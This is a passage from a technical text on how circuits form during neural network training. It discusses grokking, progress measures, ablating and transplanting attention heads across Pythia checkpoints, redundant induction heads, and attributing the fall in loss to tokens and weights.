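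Varma and colleagues (2023) explain this by the efficiency of circuits. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. On their account, the network memorises first because memorising is quick, but the general circuit is more efficient, so weight decay gradually favours it. Suppose the squared weights add up to 200 for memorising the training pairs and 50 for the general circuit, and both produce the same logits. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\theta_i^2$ is 1.00 for memorising and 0.25 for the general circuit. Switching lowers the total loss by 0.75 even if the predictions on the training pairs stay the same.

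The account also explains why the amount of data matters. Nanda and colleagues argue that memorising takes more weight as the training set grows, while the size of the general circuit stays constant. In their experiments, networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs, and those trained on 60 per cent or more generalised immediately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the efficiency account also predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on too little data. In semi-grokking, a network trained on close to the critical amount of data generalises only partly.

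Other evidence from Nanda and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The sum of squared weights fell while the circuit was forming. In a typical run without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss never rose. However, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking in all three seeds at each of two settings, so a weight penalty isn't the only thing that can have this effect.

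The general circuit as a whole lowers the total loss when that loss includes the weight penalty, but this doesn't show that each part does so on its own. Cosines in the embedding that no later step uses add to the penalty without replacing any memorised answer. On their own they slightly raise the total loss, as $a$ does in the product model with weight decay. Efficiency therefore explains why a working circuit displaces memorised answers, but not how its first fragments persisted before the circuit worked.

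Weight decay can only shrink weights, so it is also slightly misleading to say that it rewards the circuit. Any weight in the general circuit that grew must have grown because of the prediction loss. Weight decay keeps weakening the memorised answers, so the training loss never quite reaches zero and a small gradient remains. That gradient strengthens whatever improves the predictions, including the general circuit once it is partly working. The optimiser, AdamW, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient can move the weights appreciably.

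To plot the penalty separately, a researcher using AdamW has to compute it from the saved weights. The sum of the penalty and the prediction loss is only an approximate guide to training, since AdamW does not exactly follow the gradient of that sum.

The problem comes from limited data and need not arise for the induction circuit. Nanda and colleagues also trained two-layer attention-only transformers on random sequences with a repeated stretch. When they used fresh sequences at every step, the training and test losses fell together in one sharp drop as induction heads formed. When they limited the training set to 512 examples, the same task produced grokking. On fresh data, the prediction loss therefore directly reflects how much the circuit helps.

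### Permutations and in-context classification

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on a different kind of task in *A Toy Model of Universality*. Their main network takes two of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. They argue that it represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the matrices and compares the product with each possible answer. It uses two representations. The sign representation is a single number, +1 or −1, which records whether the rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The standard representation is a four-by-four matrix.

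Restricted and excluded loss again showed memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, although the phases partly overlapped. The network learned the sign representation at around epoch 250 and the standard one at around epoch 50,000, so the sign representation can't have depended on the standard one for its growth. Knowing the sign of the answer halves the number of candidates, which can lower the loss by up to log 2, or 0.69 nats, for a network that is otherwise guessing. In the finished network, removing the sign representation from the logits raised the loss from about 0.000002 to only 0.0006, whereas removing the standard one raised it to 7.23. The effect of removing the sign representation at the end of training doesn't show how useful it could have been at the start.

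This works because one part formed long before the other. Within each representation, the input and output weights changed suddenly and at roughly the same time, as they would if each were useful only with the others. The same pattern could arise if each had its own use and they happened to develop at similar speeds. The sign representation consistently came first across 50 seeds, but how many representations formed, and which others, varied, so an order seen in one run may not hold in the next.

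Reddy (2023) applied progress measures to the induction circuit in a small attention-only network that classifies an item using labelled examples in its context. The measures included first-layer attention from each label to the item before it and second-layer attention from the final item to the correct label. Reddy identified measures that change before the network can classify from context, and traced the sudden improvement in classification to three nested quantities that the network learns in sequence. Separate measures are more useful for studying the circuit's parts than a single curve for the whole circuit, but the second-layer measure has the weakness described above, since it can't become high until the first-layer attention works.

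### A test of advance warning

A measure that changes well before the loss does might warn of a new ability. Nanda and colleagues did not claim this much, and said they had no general way to predict when the sudden improvement would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, because researchers derive the measure by analysing the finished mechanism and then apply it to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

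Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, checked how much warning restricted and excluded loss would give on a different task. The network gets two whole numbers $i$ and $j$ from 0 to 47 and has to output whether they have the same parity, meaning that both are even or both odd. The training set contains 267 of the 2,304 possible pairs. Lin and Wang arrange the network's logits for all pairs in a 48-by-48 grid $Z$, on which the correct rule is a checkerboard:

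$$R_{ij} = \frac{(-1)^i(-1)^j}{48}.$$

The strength of the rule in the output is $s = \sum_{ij}(Z_{ij} - \bar Z)R_{ij}$, where $\bar Z$ is the average logit. The restricted logits are $\bar Z + sR$ and the excluded logits are $Z - sR$. As before, the excluded loss uses the training pairs, while the restricted loss here uses the test pairs.

Lin and Wang selected only runs with a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs. In all four seeds, the restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. They recorded test results every 25 epochs at this stage, so the lead amounts to about two readings. The excluded loss kept falling until around the time of generalisation, when it rose. The lead was far longer in modular addition, and some related parity tasks show progress inside the network before the test loss falls,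 so how early progress can be detected depends on the task.

The network's state had nevertheless changed much earlier. In a separate experiment, Lin and Wang raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the plateau, these shifts in timing followed no consistent order. From about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90 per cent test accuracy, more weight decay consistently brought generalisation forward and less delayed it. This supports the idea that weight decay controls how quickly the network generalises. But the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4 per cent of its starting value throughout the plateau, so a fall in that size is not a reliable sign that a general circuit is forming.

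The checkerboard is the product of two simpler patterns, $(-1)^i$ and $(-1)^j$. A circuit for this task could therefore have three parts, two that each compute the parity of one number and a third that combines them. The restricted loss reflects only the combination. Lin and Wang also looked for the combined pattern in the last hidden layer and found almost none of it until the network generalised. The parities of the individual numbers could have formed earlier without affecting either curve. Measuring each parity separately would show whether they did.

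### What the order of events can show

The obvious progress measures for the toy models are $a$ and $b$ themselves. The table gives the time at which each reaches 0.5 when both start at 0.01, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The middle row is the product model, changed so that every step moves $a$ four times as far for the same gradient.

| | $a$ reaches 0.5 | $b$ reaches 0.5 | Fall in the loss by the time $a$ reaches 0.5 |
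|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 4.06 | 4.06 | 44% |
| Product model with faster $a$ | 1.79 | 2.27 | 23% |
| Own-use model | 0.62 | 1.26 | 45% |

In the own-use model, $a$ develops first because it lowers the loss on its own. In the middle row, $a$ also develops first, but because it learns faster, since its stand-alone value is zero throughout. Parts of a large network can easily differ in learning speed because they differ in how many weights they contain and how large their gradients are.

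Expressing each part as a fraction of its final value helps in this case. The faster part, $a$, ends at 1.41 and $b$ ends at 0.71, but both reach half their final values at the same time. This rescaling doesn't help if one part has a head start. In the ordinary product model with $a$ starting at 0.4 and $b$ at 0.01, $a$ still reaches half its final value first. The researcher can at least see the head start by including the initial weights among the checkpoints.

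A measure that rises before the loss falls is no better as evidence that a part lowers the loss on its own. In the product model, the loss has fallen by only 2 per cent when both parts have reached 0.1. Parts that emerge jointly therefore produce the same early rise that a researcher might attribute to one part being useful by itself.

Checkpoints can also be too far apart to show which part changed first. With a step size of 0.01, the own-use model's parts reach 0.5 at about steps 62 and 126. If checkpoints were saved every 200 steps, both changes would fall in the first interval and their order would be unknown. Checkpoints often can't be added to a published run later, so anyone planning a new run should save more of them around the expected change. An existing run can instead be restarted from the last checkpoint before the change if its code, data and saved optimiser state are available.

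The curves also depend on which mechanism the researcher chose to measure. Restricted loss uses the frequencies that matter at the end of training, so it can't detect a frequency that the network used early and then dropped. Nanda and colleagues tried a variant that computes the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and takes the largest. The results were broadly similar, but this variant would still miss a part that the network first used in a mechanism that didn't work with waves. For the induction circuit, a measure of copying by the final second-layer head would miss the early direct contributions of first-layer heads that Singh and colleagues found.

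Even a measure that closely tracks the loss may reveal little about whether a particular step of the circuit has formed. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that existing measures describe networks with small weights without proving that the properties they track are necessary. They propose a simpler measure for modular arithmetic, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers, and report that it changes almost identically to the test loss. But this distance halves if every embedding shrinks by half. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, consecutive numbers are more than 110 degrees apart on the circle at four of the five key frequencies, so a fall in the measure there would mostly reflect shrinking weights.

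Finally, a part can form even when its role in the circuit does not lower the loss. The finished embedding in the modular-addition network had sizeable components at six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. A progress measure for the sixth would have risen during training like the others. The curve would not show whether that component was once useful, grew as a side effect of other changes, or needed another part that never formed. Distinguishing these possibilities requires an intervention, such as the clamping that Singh and colleagues compared directly with progress measures.

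## Removing and transplanting parts at saved checkpoints

Progress measures track how far a part has formed, but a part can form before it helps the model. To test directly whether it helps, a researcher can change a saved checkpoint and measure the loss again. Removing the part shows how much the model depends on it at that checkpoint. Transplanting the part, which means copying its weights from a late checkpoint into an early one, shows how much the mature part would help a model that hasn't learned it yet.

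Let A be the part and B its partner. Removing A from a checkpoint that contains both gives $L_B$, and the rise from the intact loss $L_{AB}$ is A's removal effect. Transplanting A into a checkpoint that contains neither gives $L_A$, and the fall from that checkpoint's original loss $L_0$ is A's stand-alone value. However, early checkpoints usually contain some of B already, so the transplant measures how much A lowers the loss when an early version of B is present. To get the stand-alone value, the researcher must also remove B from the early checkpoint.

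The toy models show how much this matters. Take an early checkpoint with $a = b = 0.1$ and give it a mature A, with $a = 1$:

| | Product model | Own-use model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B removed | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mature A, B removed | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A removed, early B kept | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mature A, early B kept | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Gain from A with B removed | 0 | 0.500 |
| Gain from A with early B kept | 0.095 | 0.595 |

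In the product model, A has no value without B. But transplanting the mature A into an early checkpoint lowers the loss by 0.095 if B stays in place at a tenth of its final strength. The early A and B together had lowered the loss by only 0.010, so a mature part greatly increases the effect of a weak one.

A transplant also combines weights from different points in training, a combination that training never produced. Taking the part from the next checkpoint instead of the final one would come closer to the improvement that training made.

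### An early preference for the repeated name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used both operations in *Copying Before Suppression* to study indirect object identification, the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. They followed the task through the published checkpoints of three Pythia language models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Their main measure was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. They counted a prompt as correct if this difference was positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

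All three models start near chance and end near perfect accuracy, but they get worse in between. Accuracy falls to 0.317 in the 160M model and 0.293 in the 410M model at step 2,000, and to 0.363 in the 1B model at step 1,000. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor. Accuracy also falls below chance in all nine additional 160M runs, which differ in random seed, data order or initial weights.

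Meanwhile, the models were getting better at predicting text. On a fixed sample of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, the loss of the 160M model fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.68 at step 10,000. The decline in performance on this task is therefore not visible in the average loss.

Dahiya and Blondin suspected that some heads were copying the repeated name to the output. They replaced the 144 heads in the 160M model one at a time and selected the 21 whose replacement improved the prediction. They then tested the same 21 heads on prompts with different names and sentence templates. For each head, they replaced the output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. They used an average because an output from a single other prompt could have brought in a competing name, an example of spoofing.

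Replacing the heads raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model, so these heads were harmful on the task at the floor. In the 160M model, Dahiya and Blondin also tested 200 control sets from the same layers, matched to the selected heads in where they attend and how strongly they write. None had nearly as large an effect. The result was weaker in a separately trained 160M model, where the selected set raised the difference by 0.319 and the best control set raised it by 0.316.

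Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the heads copy names. They changed only the value vectors that the heads read at the first mention of the repeated name, replacing them with those for another name. In the 160M model, the logit of the original name fell by 2.025 and that of the substitute rose by 2.257, as expected if the heads copy the name they read.

They also tested whether the model gives a name an extra boost because the name is repeated. They measured the name's logit when the name appeared in the input at neither mention, only the first, only the second, and both. With an extra boost, the two mentions together would raise the logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. At the 160M floor, they raised it by 1.052 less than that sum.

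### Transplanting the suppressing head

In the mature models, some heads lower the logit of the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin found that removing head 9 in layer 8 of the 160M model did more damage at the last checkpoint than removing any other head. At that checkpoint, the head gives 93 per cent of its attention at the last position to the second mention of the repeated name, and its output strongly lowers that name's logit. At the floor, it gives the second mention less than 1 per cent of its attention and has almost no direct effect on the name's logit. A thousand steps later, that share has risen to 85 per cent. The corresponding heads in the two larger models are also nearly inactive at the floor.

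Removing such a head at the floor would reveal little, because the head has not yet learned its function. A near-zero effect could mean that suppression would not help at that stage, or only that the model has not developed it yet. In two GPT-2 models, replacing the future suppressing head at step 1,500 barely changed the logit difference, while replacing it at the end of training lowered the difference by 1.928 in one model and 1.506 in the other.

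A transplant can distinguish between the two explanations. Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature suppressing head's query, key, value and output matrices, and its query, key and value biases, into the same head at the floor. They left the rest of the early model unchanged. The table compares the result with that of removing the head from the mature model.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference at the floor | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
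| After the transplant | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
| Accuracy after the transplant | 0.687 | 0.893 | 0.810 |
| Share of the gap to the mature model closed | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |
| Logit difference in the mature model | +3.790 | +3.093 | +3.226 |
| After removal from the mature model | +1.131 | +1.337 | +1.634 |
| Accuracy after removal | 0.777 | 0.900 | 0.993 |

The early models could therefore have used the suppressing head if they had had one. In the 410M model, transplanting the head changed the logit difference by 2.578, more than the 1.755 lost by removing it from the finished model. So a part can have a larger effect in an early model than in the finished one, perhaps because other components later take over some of its function.

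This test depends on moving the head's weights instead of its output. Dahiya and Blondin distinguish the transplant from an activation graft, in which a researcher records an activation in the mature model and pastes it into the early one. A grafted activation can include the effects of other parts of the circuit, as with the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. A transplanted head has to compute its output from the inputs the early model provides.

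A failed transplant is harder to interpret than a successful one. Heads pass information to each other by writing to and reading from particular directions in the residual stream, and these directions differ between training runs. Singh and colleagues showed this in their small two-layer transformers by fixing the first layer to the finished weights of a trained network and training only the second. Learning was much faster when both layers came from the same random seed than when the first layer came from another run, even though every first layer contained working previous-token heads. A transplant should therefore come from the same run, as in the Pythia experiments. The directions may also shift within a run, so a part that fails to help an early model may be incompatible with it.

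### The missing condition

Testing whether suppression is useful without copying involves four conditions, with the copying heads and the suppressing head each present or absent at the floor. Dahiya and Blondin's main results cover three of them. The unmodified floor model has copying only, replacing the copying heads gives a model with neither, and the transplant gives a model with both. The missing condition is suppression only, which would require transplanting the suppressing head into an early model whose copying heads have been replaced.

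In the 160M model, replacing the copying heads raised the logit difference by 0.804, and the transplant raised it by 1.602. If the suppressing head works only by cancelling what the copying heads write, the transplant should add much less once those heads have been replaced. If it still adds about 1.6, suppression is useful on its own for this task. Dahiya and Blondin used separate sets of prompts for these experiments, so all four measurements would have to be made on one shared set.

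Harm on one task also doesn't show that the copying heads raised the training loss. Names tend to recur in ordinary text, so raising the probability of a recent name may help much more often than it hurts. At the 160M floor, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.024 and the correct name 0.012, and its most likely next token was neither name on 98.7 per cent of prompts. Replacing the copying heads at the floor and measuring the loss on the Pile would settle this. If the loss rises, the heads were lowering the training loss while making this task harder.

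The effect of removing a part can also change sign as other parts form. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the entire residual-stream activation at the second mention of the name, in layers 3 to 5 of the 160M model. This raised the logit difference by 0.953 at the floor and lowered it by 4.123 at maturity. A random vector of the same length had nearly the same effect at both checkpoints, so the change of sign doesn't depend on the content of the replacement. The copying heads in the same model eventually became useful.

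At the floor, removing a single direction from the activation at the second mention lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290. That direction distinguished repeated names from new ones, so the early model may have had some use for information about repetition before the suppressing head was active. The evidence is limited because Dahiya and Blondin fitted and tested the direction on the same 300 prompts, and the direction might also carry other information.

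The researchers cannot tell why copying develops before suppression. Suppression may become useful only once something makes the repeated name a strong candidate, or the order may come from the training data. They write that distinguishing these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

Changing saved checkpoints can't settle this kind of question because the changes come after the learning has happened. Singh and colleagues make the same objection to ablating successive checkpoints. Each ablation is a causal test of the network at that moment, but the series gives only correlational evidence about what drove the learning. In the product model, if both weights start at 0.01, each reaches only 0.07 by time 2. Setting $b$ to 1 in that saved checkpoint gives a loss of 0.43. Had $b$ been 1 from the start, $a$ would have reached 0.87 by then and the loss would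 be 0.01. Because $a$ in the altered checkpoint grew while $b$ was small, the test doesn't show how fast $a$ could have grown with a large $b$. For this reason, Singh and colleagues also held some activations fixed throughout training.

### Heads that can replace each other

Induction heads, like the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, can have backups that hide their importance. Singh and colleagues' main network has eight heads in each layer and gets 99.99 per cent of its training sequences right. All eight second-layer heads behave to some extent like induction heads, and head 3 is the strongest. Removing only head 3 lowers accuracy to about 98 per cent, and so does removing the other seven instead.

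Together, the two results show that the network stays nearly as accurate with either head 3 alone or the other seven heads alone. The first result by itself might suggest that head 3 hardly matters, and the second that no other head does. With no second-layer heads, the network could not match the query to the correct label, so it would presumably get at most about 50 per cent by choosing between the two labels in the context. Head 3 would then have a stand-alone value of around 48 percentage points and a removal effect of about 2. This is why Singh and colleagues warn against relying on removals alone.

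However, "stand-alone" here only means without the other induction heads. The previous-token heads, which head 3 needs, were still present. Keeping a single induction head shows that it can replace its duplicates. Testing whether it lowers the loss on its own would require removing the previous-token heads as well.

The previous-token heads are also redundant. Singh and colleagues found three in the first layer, and only one had a strong effect when removed on its own. But when they kept just one first-layer head and one second-layer head for computing attention, each of the three gave above-chance accuracy when paired with at least one of the induction heads, and the best pair reached 90 per cent.

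*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports a similar case with four heads. The model has 51 million parameters and learned from simple stories, some of which contain a secret code that it has to repeat later. Xu selected the heads, all in the first layer, because their outputs became much more varied across prompts as the model learned the task. The table shows the results of removing them at step 4,000, when the model repeated the code correctly on 84 per cent of test prompts.

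| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy on the code | Drop in accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 |
| All sixteen | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 |

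The four separate drops add up to 0.366, and the joint drop is 1.9 times as large, as expected of parts that can replace each other. Heads in the same layer work independently, so one can't change its behaviour to compensate for another. The interaction must arise later, when the model combines their outputs or chooses an answer. For example, if each of four heads adds 2 to the logit of the correct code, and that logit is 3 higher than the next highest, removing one head leaves the answer correct but removing two makes it wrong. Measuring the logit would show whether this effect is enough to explain the result.

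Xu concludes that no single head is sufficient, but removing heads one at a time only tests whether each is necessary. Testing whether one is sufficient means removing the other three, as Singh and colleagues did with their induction heads.

The last column helps to check whether the four selected heads lower the loss on their own. Removing them raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.117, while removing four other heads from the same layer raised it by 0.096. At this checkpoint, there is little sign that the selected heads help more on ordinary text than other heads do. Removing all sixteen heads damages the model so badly that we can learn little from it about any particular function.

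Repeating the joint removal at other checkpoints gave similar results. Accuracy fell from 0.982 to 0.396 at step 800 and from 0.995 to 0.173 at step 10,000. Accuracy might have remained higher at step 800 because other heads could still perform part of the task then.

Xu's comparison with a second training run is less convincing. At step 2,000, that run had an accuracy of 0.526. Removing the heads that Xu had selected for it in layers 6 and 7 lowered its accuracy to 0.273, and removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 lowered it to 0.251. Xu infers that both runs use the same four first-layer heads. But head numbers are arbitrary when two runs start from different random weights. The control also removed only heads from layers 6 and 7, so removing any four first-layer heads might have had a similar effect in the second run. The later heads might also depend on the earlier ones, in which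 case removing both groups should do little more damage than removing one.

### Following one connection through training

A part's own use is easier to find if a researcher removes only one of the ways it affects the output. Singh and colleagues did this in their finished network by removing the output of the three previous-token heads while keeping the second layer's attention weights from an intact run. Accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. When they instead kept the second layer's value vectors and let its attention change, accuracy fell to 69.87 per cent.

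On this task, the finished previous-token heads therefore work almost entirely by directing the second layer's attention. Because the training loss depends only on the final label, they also can't lower it on their own by helping to predict other text. The remaining five first-layer heads showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy was 34.27 per cent when only the second layer's attention was kept and 99.32 per cent when only its values were kept, so these heads mainly supply content for the second layer to copy.

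A similar removal showed that first-layer heads contribute directly to the output early in training. At every checkpoint, Singh and colleagues removed this direct contribution while keeping the second layer's attention weights and value vectors. This raised the loss before the phase change, but at the end of training it lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. They suggest that the early contributions may have come from skip-trigrams.

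This is evidence that the first layer lowered the loss on its own early in training, but not necessarily that its previous-token heads did. The experiment removed the direct contributions of all eight heads together, so the early benefit may have come from the heads that later supplied content, or from a head that changed its function. Repeating the removal for only the three heads that became previous-token heads would show whether they lowered the loss before any induction head could use them.

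### When the partner is random

An untrained partner may already respond slightly to the part, so it isn't the same as an absent one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested how untrained heads respond to previous-token information. They trained a one-billion-parameter model in the same way as Pythia. By step 5,000, its layer 4 contained previous-token heads, but neither that layer nor any earlier one had strong prefix-matching heads. They recorded the output of layer 4, pasted it into the same model at random initialisation, and measured how much the untrained heads in later layers attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one.

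Pasting in the output raised the highest prefix-matching score in the untrained model from 0.076 to 0.122. This is a weak response, since 12 of the trained model's 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point during training. But the three untrained heads that scored highest with the pasted output were also among the top five at the end of training. In a second model, trained without the loss on tokens that an induction head could predict, two of the top three heads at the end of training had also responded to the pasted output at initialisation. The two models started from the same random weights, so Şahin and colleagues suggest that some heads have a tendency towards prefix matching from the start.

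This fits joint emergence. It also means that if a transplanted previous-token head helped an untrained model, some of the benefit might come from these weakly responsive heads.

The experiment doesn't show that the response lowered the loss. The untrained heads attended slightly more to the right token, but their output weights were still random and may not have raised that token's probability. Pasting in the output of layer 4 is also an activation graft, so it brings in everything the step-5,000 model had computed up to that layer. To check whether the change came from previous-token information, a researcher could remove that model's previous-token heads, record the output again, and repeat the graft.

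Şahin and colleagues also mention a reason why previous-token heads might develop without induction heads. Many words consist of several tokens, and a model can use the preceding token to combine them into a single word, which is called detokenization. This would make previous-token heads useful on their own, as would predicting "pepper" after "salt and". Later heads could then use previous-token information that the model had learned for another purpose. The patching experiment doesn't test whether this happened, because it starts with previous-token heads that have already formed.

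In the product model, averaging over random partners separates A's stand-alone value from the effect of a particular partner. Suppose a mature A, with $a = 1$, is placed next to a partner whose random starting weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The loss is 0.405 with the positive weight and 0.605 with the negative one, compared with 0.500 if the partner is absent. The average over both weights is 0.505, so A doesn't lower the loss on average, even though it does when the weight is positive. In the own-use model, the average gain would remain large.

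The same approach could work in a real network. A researcher would transplant the mature part into an early checkpoint, replace only the partner's weights with new random ones, and average the loss over many such replacements. The difference between this average and the loss of the same checkpoint without the part estimates the part's value next to partners that have no systematic relation to it. If the loss is lower still with the partner's original starting weights, the extra reduction measures how well the two happened to fit together at the beginning. The rest of the network should come from a checkpoint that already has working token embeddings and output weights, because an untrained model can't use even a useful part to improve its predictions.

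## Attributing the fall in loss to tokens and to weights

A researcher can also divide up the fall in loss that happened during training, without removing or transplanting any part of the trained network. The fall can be divided among the tokens that became easier to predict or among the weights whose changes made them easier to predict. Dividing it among tokens helps to find the ways a part lowers the loss on its own, because a previous-token head that predicts "pepper" after "salt and" lowers the loss on different tokens from an induction circuit.

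### Comparing losses token by token

The simplest method is to record the loss on every token of a fixed text at two checkpoints and subtract. Olsson and colleagues did this for the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book, using checkpoints from before and after the phase change. Most of the changes were on tokens that occur several times in the paragraph. The ending "leys" in a later mention of "The Dursleys" became much easier to predict. "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction circuit would produce both changes.

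The same subtraction can be used to compare one checkpoint with and without a part. Olsson and colleagues combined the two comparisons. They took 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, and listed how much the loss on each had changed during the phase change. They then removed one attention head at a time, listed how much each removal changed the losses, and projected the second list onto the first. A head scores highly if removing it reverses the changes in loss from the phase change. However, we can't tell from the score what the head does. In a six-layer model, one head that was not an induction head had a similar effect, which they could not explain.

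Sorting the tokens by the mechanism that could predict them makes such lists more informative. For the induction circuit, four groups are enough to start with:

| Group | Example | What can change the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying gives the right token | "leys" in a later "Dursleys" | The induction circuit lowers it |
| Copying gives a wrong token | The first "Potter" after "Mrs" | The induction circuit raises it |
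| Nearby words suggest the right token | "pepper" in the first "salt and pepper" | The previous-token head can lower it without an induction head |
| Neither helps | The first mention of an unusual name | Other parts of the network |

A program can find the first two groups by searching each text for an earlier copy of the current token. It can find the third by counting how often each token follows the two before it in the training data, and keeping only cases without an earlier copy. It is best to leave out the second "salt and pepper" in a text, since both mechanisms predict it.

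Suppose a researcher removes the previous-token head at a checkpoint where no induction head has formed. If the loss rises in the third group, the head is useful on its own. If it rises only where copying gives the right token, some later head is probably already using the previous-token information. The size of each group also matters, because a rise of 0.02 nats on 60 per cent of the tokens adds more to the average loss than a rise of 0.1 nats on 10 per cent.

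### What the score at tokens 50 and 500 leaves out

Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, also divides the loss among tokens, but by position instead of mechanism. Şahin and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a higher number means more improvement with context:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

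To find out which tokens cause the sudden improvement during the phase change, Şahin and colleagues first identified copyable tokens. A token is copyable if it and the token before it occurred as a pair earlier in the text, which is true of 31.7 per cent of their training tokens. They then recomputed the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only texts where neither was copyable, and the sudden improvement disappeared. On these texts, the normally trained model was statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the loss on copyable tokens, even though the second model seemed to get worse during training when all texts were included.

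So the jump comes mainly from copying and is poor evidence that other ways of using the context appear at the same time. Near-copies complicate the sorting. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction), so a head that attends to one may also attend to the other. When Şahin and colleagues also counted pairs with a similarity above 0.3, the copyable share rose to 52.5 per cent.

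Their rule depends on the right answer, so "Potter" after "Mrs" counts as a token that can't be copied. But the induction circuit still affects the loss there, by raising the probability of "Dursley". Misleading matches should be more common at token 500 than at token 50, because there is more earlier text to match. The recomputed difference therefore combines any improvement in the use of context with the harm from wrong copies, which could hide part of that improvement. Separating the tokens where copying misleads from those where the circuit has nothing to copy would show whether this effect matters.

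Subtracting one position's loss from the other's is a bigger problem when testing a previous-token head. If the head improves the prediction of "pepper" equally at positions 50 and 500, both losses fall by the same amount and the score doesn't change. For example, if the losses fall from 4.0 and 3.9 nats to 3.5 and 3.4, the score stays at 0.1. The score therefore doesn't reflect any reduction in loss that the head produces on its own equally at both positions, however large.

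Subtracting one loss from the other can also hide differences between whole models. Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes that advantage. It is better to plot the two losses separately for each group of tokens.

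### Tokens that need one skill or several

A token's loss can fall once or several times. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on a single skill, and polygenic if several skills each improve the prediction. They refer to the skills as quanta and assume that a model has either learned each one or not.

Their artificial example has 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others. In each, the network gets a string of 100 bits and has to report whether the sum of three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on any one subtask stays flat and then drops suddenly. The drops come at different times, so the average loss falls smoothly.

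The results for language are less clear. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. Some tokens became predictable at one model size, but most improved at several sizes, which suggests that they are polygenic. These curves compare finished models, so studying training would require repeating the analysis on checkpoints. Michaud and colleagues also warn that a sharp drop may be noise, since they had only one run of each size, and that learning may not be discrete at all.

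One skill can depend on several parts. A network that solves a parity subtask must combine all three bits, so the single drop in the loss may come from several components that were useless separately. The induction circuit would also count as one skill under this definition, although it has at least two parts. A single drop on a token therefore fits joint emergence quite well. Several drops suggest several useful additions, but each may have been useful only because of the ones before it.

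A late drop doesn't show that the skill had to wait for another, either. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to how often it helps. A skill that helps on one token in a thousand would then take ten times as long to learn as one that helps on one in a hundred, even if the two are unrelated. Their model treats skills as independent, but they say a network of dependencies might be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares their model with a "Domino" model of skill learning, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) traces domino effects either to tasks being unevenly weighted or to some tasks being composed of others.

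Michaud and colleagues also tried to connect tokens to the weights that predict them. They computed the gradient of the loss on each of 10,000 tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, and grouped tokens with similar gradients, since two tokens that use the same mechanism should depend on the same weights. Many of the 400 groups made sense. One contained tokens that continue numerical sequences, whatever the number was. But each token belongs to only one group, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic because most tokens seem to need several skills. The grouping also describes a finished model, so it doesn't show which weights lowered the loss during training.

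### Loss change allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divide the fall in loss among the weights. Their method, loss change allocation, starts from the fact that the change in a function along a path is the integral of its slope:

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \int \nabla L(\theta)\cdot d\theta .$$

The path here is the one that training took from the initial weights $\theta_0$ to the final weights $\theta_T$. In a short step from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, the change is roughly the gradient times the movement, added up over the weights:

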